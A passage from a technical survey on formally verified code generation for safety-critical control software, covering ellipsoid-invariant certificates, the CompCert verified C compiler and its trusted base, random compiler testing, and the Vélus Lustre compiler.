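Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the centre by √0.41, or about 0.64. A state inside the circle stays inside it.

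The proof also leaves room for rounding error. After one exact step, the state is at most 0.64 from the centre, so an error that moves it by up to about 0.36 can't push it out of the circle. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the rounding error in one step is less than a millionth.

In the C code, the invariant becomes a contract on the function that performs one step:

`requires x1*x1 + x2*x2 <= 1;`

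`ensures x1*x1 + x2*x2 <= 1;`

These lines use ACSL, a language for writing specifications as comments in C. WP, a plug-in for the C analysis platform Frama-C, turns contracts into formulas for a prover. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) notes that WP can also generate formulas to rule out errors such as overflow.

In *From Design to Implementation*, Wang, Jobredeaux and colleagues (2013) automated the path from Simulink to checked C. The engineer attaches a special block containing the ellipsoid to the diagram, and a modified Gene-Auto code generator writes the C and its annotations. A linear assignment turns one ellipsoid into another, as *Certifying controls and systems software* had shown for individual instructions, so the tool can work through the code line by line and calculate a new ellipsoid after each assignment. The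 proof assistant PVS proves these steps. A last check determines whether the final ellipsoid fits inside the first.

To test the chain, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of one gain in the model but kept the original ellipsoid, which limited the first state variable to about ±38.5. The ellipsoid calculated from the faulty code allowed values up to about ±57.9 after one step, so the last check failed and exposed the error.

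The prototype handled only linear controllers, with or without limits on some signals. It proved that the controller's state stays bounded when its inputs do, but not that the controller keeps an aircraft stable. The rules for calculating ellipsoids assumed exact arithmetic. PVS could not yet perform the last check, so a separate program did. Within these limits, the researchers applied the framework to a laboratory helicopter and a controller for an unmanned F/A-18, and *Verifiable Control System Development for Gas Turbine Engines* (2013) applied it to engine control.

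### The invariant holds, but the program is wrong

Suppose the code generator implements the two-variable controller like this:

`x1 = 0.5*x1 + 0.4*x2;`

`x2 = -0.4*x1 + 0.5*x2;`

The first line overwrites `x1`, so the second line uses the new value where the model uses the old one. The code actually computes

new *x*₂ = −0.4(0.5*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂) + 0.5*x*₂ = −0.2*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂.

The invariant still holds. The sum of the squares is now 0.29*x*₁² + 0.264*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.2756*x*₂². Because 2*x*₁*x*₂ is never more than *x*₁² + *x*₂², this is at most 0.422(*x*₁² + *x*₂²), so the state stays in the circle. Its values are nevertheless wrong from the first step:

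| Step | Model: *x*₁, *x*₂ | Model: *x*₁² + *x*₂² | Code: *x*₁, *x*₂ | Code: *x*₁² + *x*₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5, −0.4 | 0.41 | 0.5, −0.2 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.09, −0.4 | 0.168 | 0.17, −0.168 | 0.057 |

If *x*₂ drives a control surface, the surface moves half as far as it should on the first step. The method of Wang and colleagues would not detect this error, because it calculates each ellipsoid from the assignments in the code, and the final ellipsoid fits inside the circle. It would even miss a reversed sign on the first 0.5, because each step would then multiply the distance by at most 0.9. Their own sign error was detected only because it broke the invariant.

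A property certificate therefore shows only that the code has the stated property. Code that set both variables to zero at every step would also pass. The certificate may be enough if the safety argument depends only on the state staying in the circle. If the argument also depends on how quickly the aircraft responds, the engineer needs a certificate for that property too, or a proof that the code matches the model.

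Proving a match requires a correspondence between the two programs, like the one CopilotVerifier checks. Axon, an experimental compiler, generates a certificate containing such a correspondence for its optimisations. For each instruction in the optimised program, the certificate identifies an instruction in the original and lists pairs of expressions that must have equal values (*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, 2026). For the faulty controller, a pair equating *x*₂ in the model with `x2` in the code would fail after one step, when the values are −0.4 and −0.2. Axon's checker has about 1,000 lines, and its correctness proof has more than 4,500 (*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, 2026).

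### Contracts from a block library

A contract can also describe exactly what the code must compute. For the controller, the following line would expose the overwritten variable, if the engineer adds a small allowance for rounding:

`ensures x2 == -0.4*\old(x1) + 0.5*\old(x2);`

Here `\old` means the value before the step. Writing such contracts by hand for every model would take too long, but models consist of standard blocks. *Block Library Driven Translation Validation for Dataflow Models in Safety Critical Systems* (Dieumegard, Toom and Pantel, 2016) specifies each kind of block once. Its method then inserts the right contract wherever the block appears in the generated C, and Frama-C checks the code against it.

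The main example is a block that delays a signal by a fixed number of steps. Suppose the delay is three steps, the block holds 4, 7 and 9, and the next input is 5. The contract requires an output of 4, after which the block must hold 7, 9 and 5. Code that updated the memory too early would output 7 and fail the check.

Even this simple block has 144 configurations. The length of the delay and the initial values can come from settings or from input signals, an optional reset can respond to four kinds of event, and the data can have several types. Before anyone uses the specification, an automatic solver checks that every valid combination of settings matches exactly one configuration. The check took a few seconds for most blocks, but up to 100 times longer for some.

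The contracts are only as accurate as the specification, and Simulink has no complete official definition to base it on. Dieumegard and colleagues were still building a test system to compare their specifications with Simulink's simulation. They also left requirements for the whole model, such as "the output never exceeds 10", to later work. The block contracts should help a prover prove such requirements, because it could reason from what each block does instead of from the C code.

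### Why the methods stayed in research

Much of the explanation is that a property certificate needs a formal property, annotations that support it and a prover that can handle the relevant mathematics. NASA's researchers had to write templates for each domain, and Wang and colleagues had to add theorems about ellipsoids to PVS. A company that buys a general-purpose code generator would need specialists to do similar work for its own models, whereas back-to-back tests work on almost any model without new theory.

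The saving is also modest, because a proof that the controller's state stays bounded replaces little of the review and testing that DAL A requires. Unlike Necula's proofs, which covered machine code, the NASA and autocoding proofs cover source code, where properties such as matrix symmetry are easier to state. They therefore apply to the machine code only if the compiler preserves the proved properties.

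### Progress since 2025

Khalife, Garoche and Farhood (2025), in *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code*, removed two of the limits on credible autocoding. They can prove properties of the controller and the vehicle together, without changing the controller's code. They describe the vehicle in ghost code, extra statements inside comments that Frama-C reads and the compiler ignores. The description allows for uncertainty about the real vehicle's behavior. They demonstrated this on a four-thruster hovercraft and a rotating mechanical system. They also proved narrower properties of controllers already field-tested on an unmanned aircraft and an underwater vehicle.

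They also account for rounding. Their method calculates a bound on the error, shrinks the target ellipsoid to leave room for it, and proves in exact arithmetic that the state lands in the smaller ellipsoid. The general formula is conservative. For the two-variable controller above, it allows an error of about 0.13 in each variable, although the exact limit is about 0.25. For one class of controllers, engineers can check a matrix condition numerically and give the result to Frama-C as an axiom, which adds that calculation to the trusted base.

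Other researchers are making certificates easier to find. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, trains neural networks to propose functions that prove stability or invariance, then uses a solver to check them against the full model. These certificates apply to the model, so they don't show that the code has the same properties. *Planning to Stop* (2026) states a similar limit on its robot motion certificates, whose guarantee carries over to the robot only if the controller implements the certified contract. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) has language models write the code and its ACSL contracts together, because a prover may fail on code that wasn't written with the proof in mind.

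Recent work again applies proof-carrying code to the operating system kernel. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel after a built-in verifier has checked them. The verifier rejects some safe programs because it approximates the values that variables can take. In one example, a variable can only be 0 or −134, but the verifier also analyzes a branch that runs only if the variable is −136. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed sending such cases to a solver outside the kernel. The solver proves that the branch is unreachable, here in 715 steps, and the kernel checks the proof. The solver can have more than 500,000 lines of code, but only the checker, which has about 5,000, has to be trusted. With this change, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected.

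*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype that would move more of the verification work out of the kernel. Each program arrives with its loop invariants and a proof, and the kernel only checks them. The prototype covers a subset of eBPF. Its developers regard the safety policy as a central design problem because it must cover every service the kernel offers and change as the kernel does. They also list an issue familiar from safety-critical software: the proof is about the eBPF instructions, but the kernel may translate these into machine code before running them.

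## CompCert: a C compiler proved correct once for all programs

Contracts and stability proofs about C code need a compiler that preserves them, and CompCert is a C compiler proved to do so. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, first released it publicly in 2008, according to CompCert's project page, and the German company AbsInt sells it. The developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and used it to prove that the compiler preserves a program's meaning.

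### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem in *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) applies whenever the compiler turns a source program *S* into assembly code *T* without reporting an error. Every observable behaviour of *T* is then either one that *S* allows or an improvement on an allowed behaviour, with something more defined in place of undefined behaviour. If *S* has no undefined behaviour, every observable behaviour of *T* is therefore one that *S* allows.

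For example, if a program computes `f() + g()`, where `f` prints "f" and `g` prints "g", C allows the output "fg" or "gf". CompCert calls `g` first, so the compiled program always prints "gf".

The theorem applies only when CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that CompCert will accept a given program. In practice, CompCert accepts almost all of standard C, including everything allowed by the 2004 edition of MISRA-C, a set of rules for writing C in critical systems.

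The observable inputs and outputs include calls to the operating system and accesses to volatile variables, which C programs use to communicate with hardware. Ordinary arithmetic and memory accesses are not observable, so the compiler can rearrange them.

Suppose the C code for the limiter, whose output must never exceed 10, commands an actuator by writing to a volatile variable. If an engineer proves that the C program never writes a value above 10 to that variable, it follows from the semantic preservation theorem that the assembly code never does either. CompCert's manual states this result for any property of observable behaviour, as a corollary of the theorem.

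The corollary doesn't apply directly to a property of an internal variable, such as "the stored sum stays below 50", because the compiler may delete that variable. The engineer can instead use the internal property to prove a property of the outputs in the source program. CompCert also has annotations that make a variable's value observable at a chosen point in the program.

The theorem does not cover timing or stack use because the definition of C does not specify how long an addition takes or how large the stack is. The source program therefore has no timing or stack use for the compiler to preserve, and two correct translations of one control step could take 3 and 7 milliseconds. CompCert's proof also assumes unlimited memory. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) point out in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that `malloc`, the function that requests memory, never fails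 in CompCert's model. A program can satisfy the theorem and still run out of stack on the real machine, so the team has to establish limits on time and stack depth separately, from the compiled program.

### One proof for every output

CompCert has a single proof that covers all source programs. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) explains that Rocq checks this proof automatically each time someone builds CompCert from source. CompCert's *Downloads* page therefore lists Rocq among the tools needed for the build. Once built, CompCert runs like any other compiler and produces ordinary assembly code with no proof attached, unlike Necula and Lee's method, which delivered a proof with each packet filter.

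An assessor therefore has to confirm which version of the compiler the project used and that the proof for that version passed, but has nothing to check in the compiler's output. A team that modifies a proved part of CompCert must repair the proof and run Rocq again. Customers who buy the ready-made compiler rely on AbsInt to have done this. According to Leroy and colleagues, AbsInt runs the prover under Linux and then builds both the Linux and Windows versions from the same generated files.

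### From C to assembly in 15 passes

A direct proof from C to assembly would be unmanageable, so the developers divided the compiler into 15 passes and proved each one separately. Between C and assembly the program goes through eight intermediate languages, each with its own formal definition:

| Language | What CompCert does to reach it |
|---|---|
| Clight | Fixes the order of evaluation and moves assignments and calls out of expressions |
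| C#minor | Writes out type conversions and address calculations that C leaves implicit |
| Cminor | Places variables in the stack frame if the program uses their addresses |
| CminorSel | Selects operations that the processor offers |
| RTL | Turns each function into a graph of simple instructions with unlimited temporary variables |
| LTL | Assigns those variables to real registers or stack slots |
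| Linear | Arranges the graph as a sequence with labels and jumps |
| Mach | Lays out the stack frame |
| Asm | Generates assembly instructions, still as a data structure and not as text |

Several passes optimise the program in RTL. They insert the bodies of small functions at the point of call, replace variables with constants where their values are known, reuse results already computed, and remove code that has no effect. Because semantic preservation composes, the 15 proofs together cover compilation from C to Asm. In 2016 the proof was 100,000 lines of Coq and had taken six person-years.

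### An assignment through a simulation diagram

Each of these proofs uses a simulation diagram, which relates the steps of a program before a pass to its steps afterwards. Blazy (2023), in *Verified compilation*, introduces the idea with a toy compiler for a machine that calculates on a stack. The compiler turns the assignment `x := x + 1` into four instructions. If `x` starts at 4, they run as follows:

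| Instruction | Stack afterwards | `x` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Push the value of `x` | 4 | 4 |
| Push 1 | 1, 4 | 4 |
| Add the top two values | 5 | 4 |
| Store the top value in `x` | empty | 5 |

The proof needs a matching relation between source states and machine states. Here two states match if all variables have equal values in both, the stack is empty, and the machine is about to run the code for the rest of the source program. The two states match before the assignment. The source program then takes one step and the machine takes four, after which the states match again. They need not match in between, when the stack holds intermediate values.

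The proof uses an arbitrary number *n* instead of 4. The machine pushes *n*, pushes 1, adds them and stores *n* + 1, as the source requires. If the compiler pushed 2 by mistake, the machine would store *n* + 2 in `x`, and the proof would fail. The developers of a real compiler have to complete such a diagram for every kind of step in the language. They can then chain the diagrams, one per step, to cover runs of any length.

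Some source steps produce no machine instructions. If a faulty compiler deleted an endless loop with an empty body, each iteration would match zero machine steps and the states would still match, but the compiled program would continue past the loop while the source program ran forever. To exclude such errors, the proof assigns each source state a natural number that must decrease whenever a source step matches no machine steps. A natural number can't decrease forever, so a source program that runs forever must keep producing machine steps.

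These diagrams show that the compiled program can do whatever the source program does. The theorem requires the reverse, that the compiled program does nothing else. This follows easily because assembly code has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, so if it can behave as the source does, it can't behave in any other way. C permits several evaluation orders, so the compilation step that fixes the order has to be proved in the other direction, from its output back to its source.

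### Checking an unproved register allocator

Register allocation decides which variables share the processor's few registers, and good methods for it are intricate. Since 2013, CompCert has used an unproved allocator and a proved checker that examines the allocator's result in every compilation.

Suppose a function computes `sum = a + b` and then `diff = a - b`, with `a` in register 1 and `b` in register 2. The allocator proposes register 1 for `sum` as well. If `a` is 7 and `b` is 3, the first line replaces the 7 with 10, and the second line computes 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 4. The checker must reject this proposal because the second line uses `a`, which register 1 no longer holds. Without the second line, `a` would not be used again, and sharing the register would be correct.

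A bad allocation can therefore delay the team but can't produce a wrong program. Blazy adds that a checker can be simpler to prove correct than the algorithm it checks.

Monniaux and Boulmé found one theoretical weakness in this arrangement. Rocq's logic treats the allocator as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. The real allocator is written in OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and keeps some data in global variables, so two identical calls might return different results. This would cause harm only if CompCert called the allocator twice on the same input and went wrong because the results differed, which Monniaux and Boulmé consider unlikely.

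### What the proof leaves to trust

According to an estimate in the manual, the proof covers about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms, including all optimisation and code generation. Monniaux and Boulmé searched the rest for faults that CompCert's developers had already found and fixed.

| Trusted part | Why it matters | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | It checks the proof | About one critical bug a year in Rocq, but none known to have affected CompCert |
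| Extraction and the OCaml compiler | They turn the Rocq program into a working compiler | None known to cause wrong code |
| Definition of C | It fixes what the source program means | Some writes to bit fields, which are parts of a machine word, gave an "undefined" value |
| Front end, except the parser and type checker | It turns the source text into the form that the proof starts from | An array got three bytes instead of four |
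| Definition of assembly code | It fixes what each instruction does | Incomplete lists of the registers that some operations overwrite |
| Expansion of built-in operations | It replaces operations such as "copy this block of memory" with real instructions | Wrong code for memory copies on four processor families |
| Printing of assembly code | It writes each instruction as text | Operands of a multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order |

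The memory copy fault was the most dangerous kind, because the program compiled, assembled and linked without any warning. It came from an incorrect test of whether two operands used the same register. The printing fault survived because CompCert emits that instruction only if the programmer asks for it.

The incomplete register lists show how a valid proof can rest on a false description of the machine. They apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert kept no long-lived values in the registers concerned. But they could have if the developers had added an optimisation for 64-bit ARM processors that avoids saving the return address unnecessarily in functions that call no other function. Some operations could then have overwritten the address, making the compiled program wrong even though every proof succeeded.

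Most of the faults were in the last stage, where CompCert expands and prints instructions, and none were in the proved parts. Academic researchers have paid more attention to the extraction from Rocq to OCaml, where Monniaux and Boulmé found no faults. They recommend systematically testing every printed instruction and every expansion case, which is ordinary software engineering.

CompCert also relies on an external assembler and linker, which some projects check separately, and on libraries from other compilers. In 2016 the developers extended the theorem to programs whose files CompCert compiles one by one, but the theorem does not cover how CompCert's code interacts with code from other compilers. For example, when a 32-bit number is in a 64-bit register, both compilers must follow the same convention for the upper half. If CompCert's code depends on zeros there and the other compiler's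 code leaves old data, the program may compute a wrong value.

A project can reduce its dependence on the front end. CompCert's product page describes an option that prints the program as C after the front end has simplified it. If the team runs its static analyser or prover on that version, the code it checks includes any error the front end introduced, so the analysis can expose it.

### What random testing found in 2011

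*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known comparison of CompCert with other compilers. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a checksum of their global variables at the end. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and investigated any compiler whose checksum disagreed with the majority, a method called differential testing.

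The comparison works only if each program has exactly one meaning. Csmith's programs must therefore avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and must not depend on the 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler. Csmith analyses each piece of code before adding it and guards risky arithmetic with checks. Even so, development versions of Csmith sometimes produced undefined programs that compiled and ran normally. Developers of the analysis platform Frama-C caught some of these, as Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) reports.

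In three years the researchers reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Each compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

| Compiler | Wrong code | Crashes and similar failures |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | 66 | 136 |
| GCC | 29 | 50 |
| CompCert | 6, all in the unproved front end | "A handful", plus 2 faults that the assembler caught |

The other eight compilers account for most of the remaining bugs. The counts are not a fair way to rank the compilers, because the researchers spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM, whose developers fixed bugs quickly. The locations of the bugs are more informative. Many of the bugs in GCC and LLVM were in the optimisers, but the researchers found no optimiser bugs in CompCert.

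One of the six front-end faults concerned the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert 1.6 compiled it to false. The two faults that the assembler caught arose because CompCert's definition of PowerPC assembly did not limit the size of a number that must fit in 16 bits. After the reports, Leroy extended the proved part of the compiler to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types. The researchers then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code.

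Switching off optimisation, as old advice recommends, reduces the risk of wrong code but doesn't remove it. When the study tested this, GCC still had two of the wrong-code bugs and LLVM had nine.

Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, so the result provides little evidence about the arithmetic in most control software. CompCert's developers added a full formalisation and proof of floating-point arithmetic in July 2012, after the study. The figures for GCC and LLVM are out of date because both compilers have changed greatly since then.

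Users have kept finding faults in CompCert, again mostly in parts that the proof doesn't cover. The release notes for version 3.3, CompCert (2018), record wrong code for some data structures with several bit fields. An unproved step then rewrote bit fields as ordinary operations, and in 2021 the developers moved the handling of bit fields into the proved part. *ISO C conformance*, a list of changes from 2024, records a wrong instruction for setting up the stack frame on x86 processors under Windows. The February 2026 notes for version 3.17 list front-end errors in `switch` statements and in calculations that the compiler performs before the program runs.

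A project that uses CompCert should therefore follow its bug reports, as it would for any compiler. It can concentrate on reports about the front end, built-in operations and assembly output, and on those about features its own code uses.

### Optimised code in a flight-control trial

Airbus tested whether a verified compiler could make optimisation acceptable in software at the strictest assurance level. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues (2012) describe the trial in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*. The test program was functionally equivalent to complete flight-control software. Engineers drew it as about 3,600 SCADE sheets, using 145 kinds of block, and a qualified code generator turned each sheet into a C function.

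Airbus normally compiled such code without optimisation. Each kind of block then always compiles to nearly the same few instructions, so engineers can verify the patterns for 145 blocks instead of the object code of 3,600 sheets. The resulting code is slow because it writes each block's result to memory and reads it back for the next block.

The researchers compiled the generated files with CompCert 1.9 and compared the resulting code with the output of Airbus's usual compiler, which they do not name. They measured code size and used AbsInt's a3 to calculate an upper limit on worst-case execution time from the executable and a model of the processor.

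| Part of the program | Change in worst-case time | Change in code size |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −10.6% | −13.8% |
| Sheets with average worst-case time | −12.6% | −14.3% |
| Slowest sheets | −3.8% | −12.4% |
| Sheets with the least code | −2.0% | −14.6% |

Most of the gain came from keeping values in registers instead of memory. The slowest sheets gained little because they spend much of their time waiting for hardware, which no compiler can speed up. A few sheets became slower, partly because CompCert generated longer code at the start and end of their functions.

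The worst-case analysis needed help with optimised code. For example, if a program converted a floating-point number to an integer and used it as an index into a ten-entry table, the a3 tool couldn't determine that the index lay between 0 and 9. It therefore had to assume that the program might read from anywhere in memory. With the old compiler, a script supplied the missing range at a fixed distance from the start of each block's code, but optimisation changes these distances.

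CompCert's annotations solve this problem. The programmer writes the range next to the variable in the C code, and CompCert adds a comment to the assembly code that names the register holding the variable. The theorem treats each annotation as if it printed the variable's value, so the compiled program must reach the annotations in the same order and with the same values. The processor executes no extra instructions. CompCert does not check whether the range is correct, so if the index could reach 12, the time limit might be wrong.

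The trial compared optimised with unoptimised code, so it does not show that CompCert optimises better than its competitors. It also did not establish how a project could satisfy the certification rules with such code. Other teams have since qualified CompCert for a computer on ATR's regional aircraft and at the engine maker MTU. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes the work at MTU.

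On 64-bit ARM processors, CompCert's code now runs at about 90 per cent of the speed of code from GCC 11 at its first level of optimisation, according to the manual. It runs about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, which is the relevant comparison for a project that currently forbids optimisation. CompCert doesn't optimise loops aggressively, so programs with many matrix calculations do worse. In 2016, Leroy and colleagues found CompCert's code 15 per cent slower than GCC's at the second level of optimisation and 20 per cent slower at the third, but they used the much older GCC 4.

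### Showing first that the source is free of undefined behaviour

All of this depends on the source having no undefined behaviour. Blazy gives the example of a program that stores 12 and 34 in a two-element array and then prints a third element. CompCert adds no check on the index, so the compiled program will probably print whatever is next in memory. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the source program's behaviour was undefined.

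Testing the compiled program may not reveal undefined behaviour in the source. If a program divides 1 by 0 and never uses the result, CompCert removes the division as useless code, and the program ends normally. If a small change makes the program use the result, CompCert keeps the division, and the program may crash. Engineers therefore have to look for undefined behaviour in the source itself, and they have several kinds of tool for doing so.

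CompCert includes an interpreter that runs a C program step by step according to the formal definition of C. On the array example, it stops and reports undefined behaviour at the faulty access. It can also explore every permitted order of evaluation, which ordinary tests can't do. However, it examines only the inputs the engineer supplies, so it can find errors but can't show that there are none.

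To cover all inputs, a team needs a sound static analyser, such as Astrée, or a program prover, such as Frama-C with its WP plug-in. The prover takes more work because engineers have to write contracts, but it can settle cases where an analyser raises false alarms.

The analyser may itself contain errors. Blazy and others therefore developed Verasco, an analyser proved correct in Coq. If Verasco accepts a program, the program can't perform an undefined operation. Verasco analyses programs in C#minor, one of CompCert's intermediate languages, so its theorem can be combined with CompCert's. For a program that Verasco accepts, every behaviour of the assembly code is a behaviour of the C#minor program, with no further condition.

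The C standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined, but CompCert defines it as wrapping around. If a program averages two sensor readings whose sum is too large for its signed integer type, the sum wraps around and the average is wrong. CompCert's theorem guarantees that the compiled code will produce that same wrong average.

A proof tool and a compiler can also use different definitions of C. Monniaux and Boulmé report that Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified operating system kernel seL4, gave this as a reason not to rely on CompCert. The seL4 proofs use a different proof assistant and their own definition of C, and he could not be certain that this definition matches CompCert's. He considered it safer to compile the kernel with GCC and validate the result.

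A project that generates its code can avoid part of this problem if the generator produces one of CompCert's intermediate languages instead of C. The generator's proof can then use CompCert's own definition of that language, as Vélus does for a subset of Lustre.

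## Compilers proved correct from the modelling language down

CompCert's theorem starts at C, so it can't show that a property of the model still holds in the C code. Vélus, a research compiler developed mainly at Inria and the École normale supérieure in Paris, extends the proof to start from the dataflow language Lustre. It translates Lustre into Clight, the first of CompCert's intermediate languages, which CompCert then compiles. The developers wrote the translation and its proof in Rocq. Another research compiler, HELIX, starts from a more abstract source, a formula over real numbers, but stops before machine code.

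### A counter in Lustre

A Lustre program consists of nodes, which turn input streams into output streams. As in Copilot, a stream has one value per time step. The following node adds up its input `inc` and resets the sum to 0 whenever `res` is true. It simplifies an example that *A Formally Verified Compiler for Lustre* (Bourke, Brun and colleagues, 2017) uses to introduce the language.

```
node count(inc: int; res: bool) returns (n: int)
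let
  n = if res then 0 else (0 fby n) + inc;
tel
```

The operator `fby` means "followed by". The stream `0 fby n` starts with 0 and then repeats `n` one step late, like a delay block.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `inc` | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| `res` | false | false | false | true | false |
| `0 fby n` | 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| `n` | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

In Lustre's formal semantics, a node is a set of equations between whole streams. An output corresponds to an input if some choice of streams for the variables satisfies every equation at every step, so the order of the equations doesn't matter. An equation such as `x = x + 1` has no solution, so the compiler rejects any variable that depends on itself within a step. The counter is allowed because `n` depends only on its previous value.

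Some parts of a program run only on certain steps. The expression `x when k` has a value only when `k` is true, and the semantics marks the other steps as "absent". A separate type check rejects programs that combine streams that are absent on different steps, for example by adding `x` to `x when k`.

### From equations to C

Vélus turns the counter into C in five stages:

| Stage | The counter afterwards |
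|---|---|
| Normalisation | Two equations: `c = 0 fby n` and `n = if res then 0 else c + inc` |
| Transition code | `c` starts at 0, `n` is as before, and the next `c` is `n` |
| Scheduling | First calculate `n`, then update `c` |
| Object-like code | A `reset` method stores 0 in `c`; a `step` method calculates `n` from `c` and then stores `n` in `c` |
| Clight | A record that holds `c`, and one C function for each method |

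In simplified form, the body of the C function for one step is:

```
if (res) n = 0; else n = self->c + inc;
self->c = n;
return n;
```

Normalisation gives each delay its own equation, so the delay can become one stored variable. Transition code describes how the stored variables change from one step to the next, without yet fixing an order. Scheduling then puts each calculation after the ones it depends on, and each update after the last use of the old value. The scheduler also tries to group operations that run under the same condition, so a later pass can merge their `if` statements. The scheduler is an unproved OCaml program, but a check in Rocq validates its result every time, like CompCert's check on register allocation.

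The hardest part of the proof is the move from streams to stored variables, because the Lustre semantics has no memory. Bourke and colleagues therefore added a second semantics that lists the values each stored variable should take. For the counter, this list is the `0 fby n` row of the first table. The proof shows that, for every input, `c` holds the right entry before every step. Before step 3, for example, `c` holds 7. The function adds 1 and stores 8, which is the entry for step 4. The most delicate case is a node that is inactive on some step. The program doesn't call the node's function on that step, so the proof has to show that the node's memory stays unchanged.

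In the translation to Clight, when one node uses another, the C record for the first contains the record for the second. The proof must show that each field has enough space, is correctly aligned and keeps its value when the program writes to another field.

Vélus passes Clight to CompCert as a data structure rather than as C text. The program therefore bypasses CompCert's C front end, where random testing found the wrong-code bugs in 2011.

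### The end-to-end theorem and its conditions

Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet, in *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler* (2025), prove the strongest version of the theorem. It has three conditions:

- Vélus compiles the program without reporting an error.
- Every input value has the declared type.
- The program has no run-time errors on these inputs.

The assembly program then runs forever, and at each step it reads the inputs and writes the outputs that the Lustre equations define. With the inputs in the first table, the compiled counter must write 2, 7, 8, 0 and 3. A corollary rules out any other behaviour. Any property proved of the Lustre program's outputs therefore holds for the assembly program too.

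The third and less convenient condition of the 2017 theorem was that the equations have a solution for the given inputs. They have no solution if an operation is undefined. For example, if a node divides 42 by a countdown from 3 and nothing restarts the countdown, the divisor reaches 0 on the fourth step, and the node has no meaning for that input, even on the first three steps. The 2025 semantics gives errors an explicit value, so an engineer can reason about when they occur. The researchers also proved that the compiler's type and dependency checks rule out all errors except those from arithmetic and logical operators.

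Vélus can rule out the remaining errors in many programs with a simple check. The program must never convert a floating-point number to an integer, because the conversion fails for extreme values. It may divide integers only by constants other than 0 and −1. (Dividing the most negative integer by −1 overflows.) It may shift bits only by a constant smaller than the processor's word size. If a program fails the check, Vélus prints a warning, and the engineer has to show in some other way that no error can occur. The engineer must show this for the Lustre program, not the generated code, because the theorem guarantees nothing about the code once an error has occurred.

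Vélus doesn't treat overflow in addition as an error, because it takes its wrap-around integers from CompCert. A prover that assumes unlimited integers would therefore use a different definition of Lustre from the compiler's. *Verifying Synchronous Dataflow Programs with SMTCoq* (2026) describes a way to prevent such mismatches by proving properties of a program against the same Lustre semantics that the compiler's proof uses. An automatic solver does the work specific to each program, and Rocq rebuilds and checks the solver's proof.

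The theorem covers a complete program whose main loop reads inputs from volatile variables and writes outputs to others. In a real controller, a timer or an operating system usually calls the step function, and in 2017 the developers were still working on a verified way to integrate the code into such a system. Vélus can also generate a test entry point that prints the outputs at each step, but the proof doesn't cover this entry point. As with CompCert, running time needs a separate analysis.

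### Resets and state machines

The 2017 version accepted only normalised programs and did not support state machines, which engineers use to describe modes such as "climb" and "cruise". The developers have since added a proved normalisation pass and extended the compiler in stages to support state machines.

The first addition was an operator that restarts a node. Bourke, Brun and Pouzet (2020), in *Mechanized Semantics and Verified Compilation for a Dataflow Synchronous Language with Reset*, explain that without it every node needs an input like `res`, and every node that contains it has to pass the signal down. With the operator, the counter no longer needs `res`:

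`n = (restart count every r)(inc);`

If `r` is true on step 4, the stored value returns to 0 and the node runs as usual. With the same `inc` values as before, the output is 2, 7, 8, 4 and 7. In the semantics, each restart begins a fresh copy of the node. The developers introduced transition code for this extension because it lets the compiler schedule a node's restart separately from its normal step.

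Bourke, Pesin and Pouzet extended Vélus to state machines in *Verified Compilation of Synchronous Dataflow with State Machines* (2023). Their main example is a motor that feeds paper, with two main states, Feeding and Holding, that each contain a smaller state machine. Vélus first rewrites a state machine as blocks that select the active equations and restart them when needed, then rewrites those blocks as ordinary equations. The developers proved each step correct. The stronger theorem of 2025 doesn't yet cover state machines, so a program that uses them still depends on the older condition that its equations have a solution.

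Vélus still rejects some valid programs. It compiles each node separately and rejects a program if a node's output feeds back into its input within one step, even when that output doesn't depend on that input. Replacing the call with the node's equations would remove the apparent loop. Patiachvili (2025), in *Inlining in a Verified Synchronous Language Compiler*, implemented this replacement, but by November 2025 had not finished the proof that it preserves semantics.

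### HELIX: from a formula to LLVM IR

Vélus programs already use floating-point numbers, so a proof about real numbers needs a separate argument about rounding before it applies to the program. *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2025) includes this argument in the compiler's proof. It translates a mathematical formula through five languages of its own to LLVM IR, the intermediate form that the Clang compiler also uses.

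| Language | Numbers | What the translation adds |
|---|---|---|
| HCOL | Abstract real numbers | The formula as a flow of data between vector operations |
| Σ-HCOL | Abstract real numbers, with marks for missing values | Loops, still implicit |
| MSHCOL | Abstract real numbers | Blocks of memory |
| RHCOL | Real numbers | A sequence of instructions |
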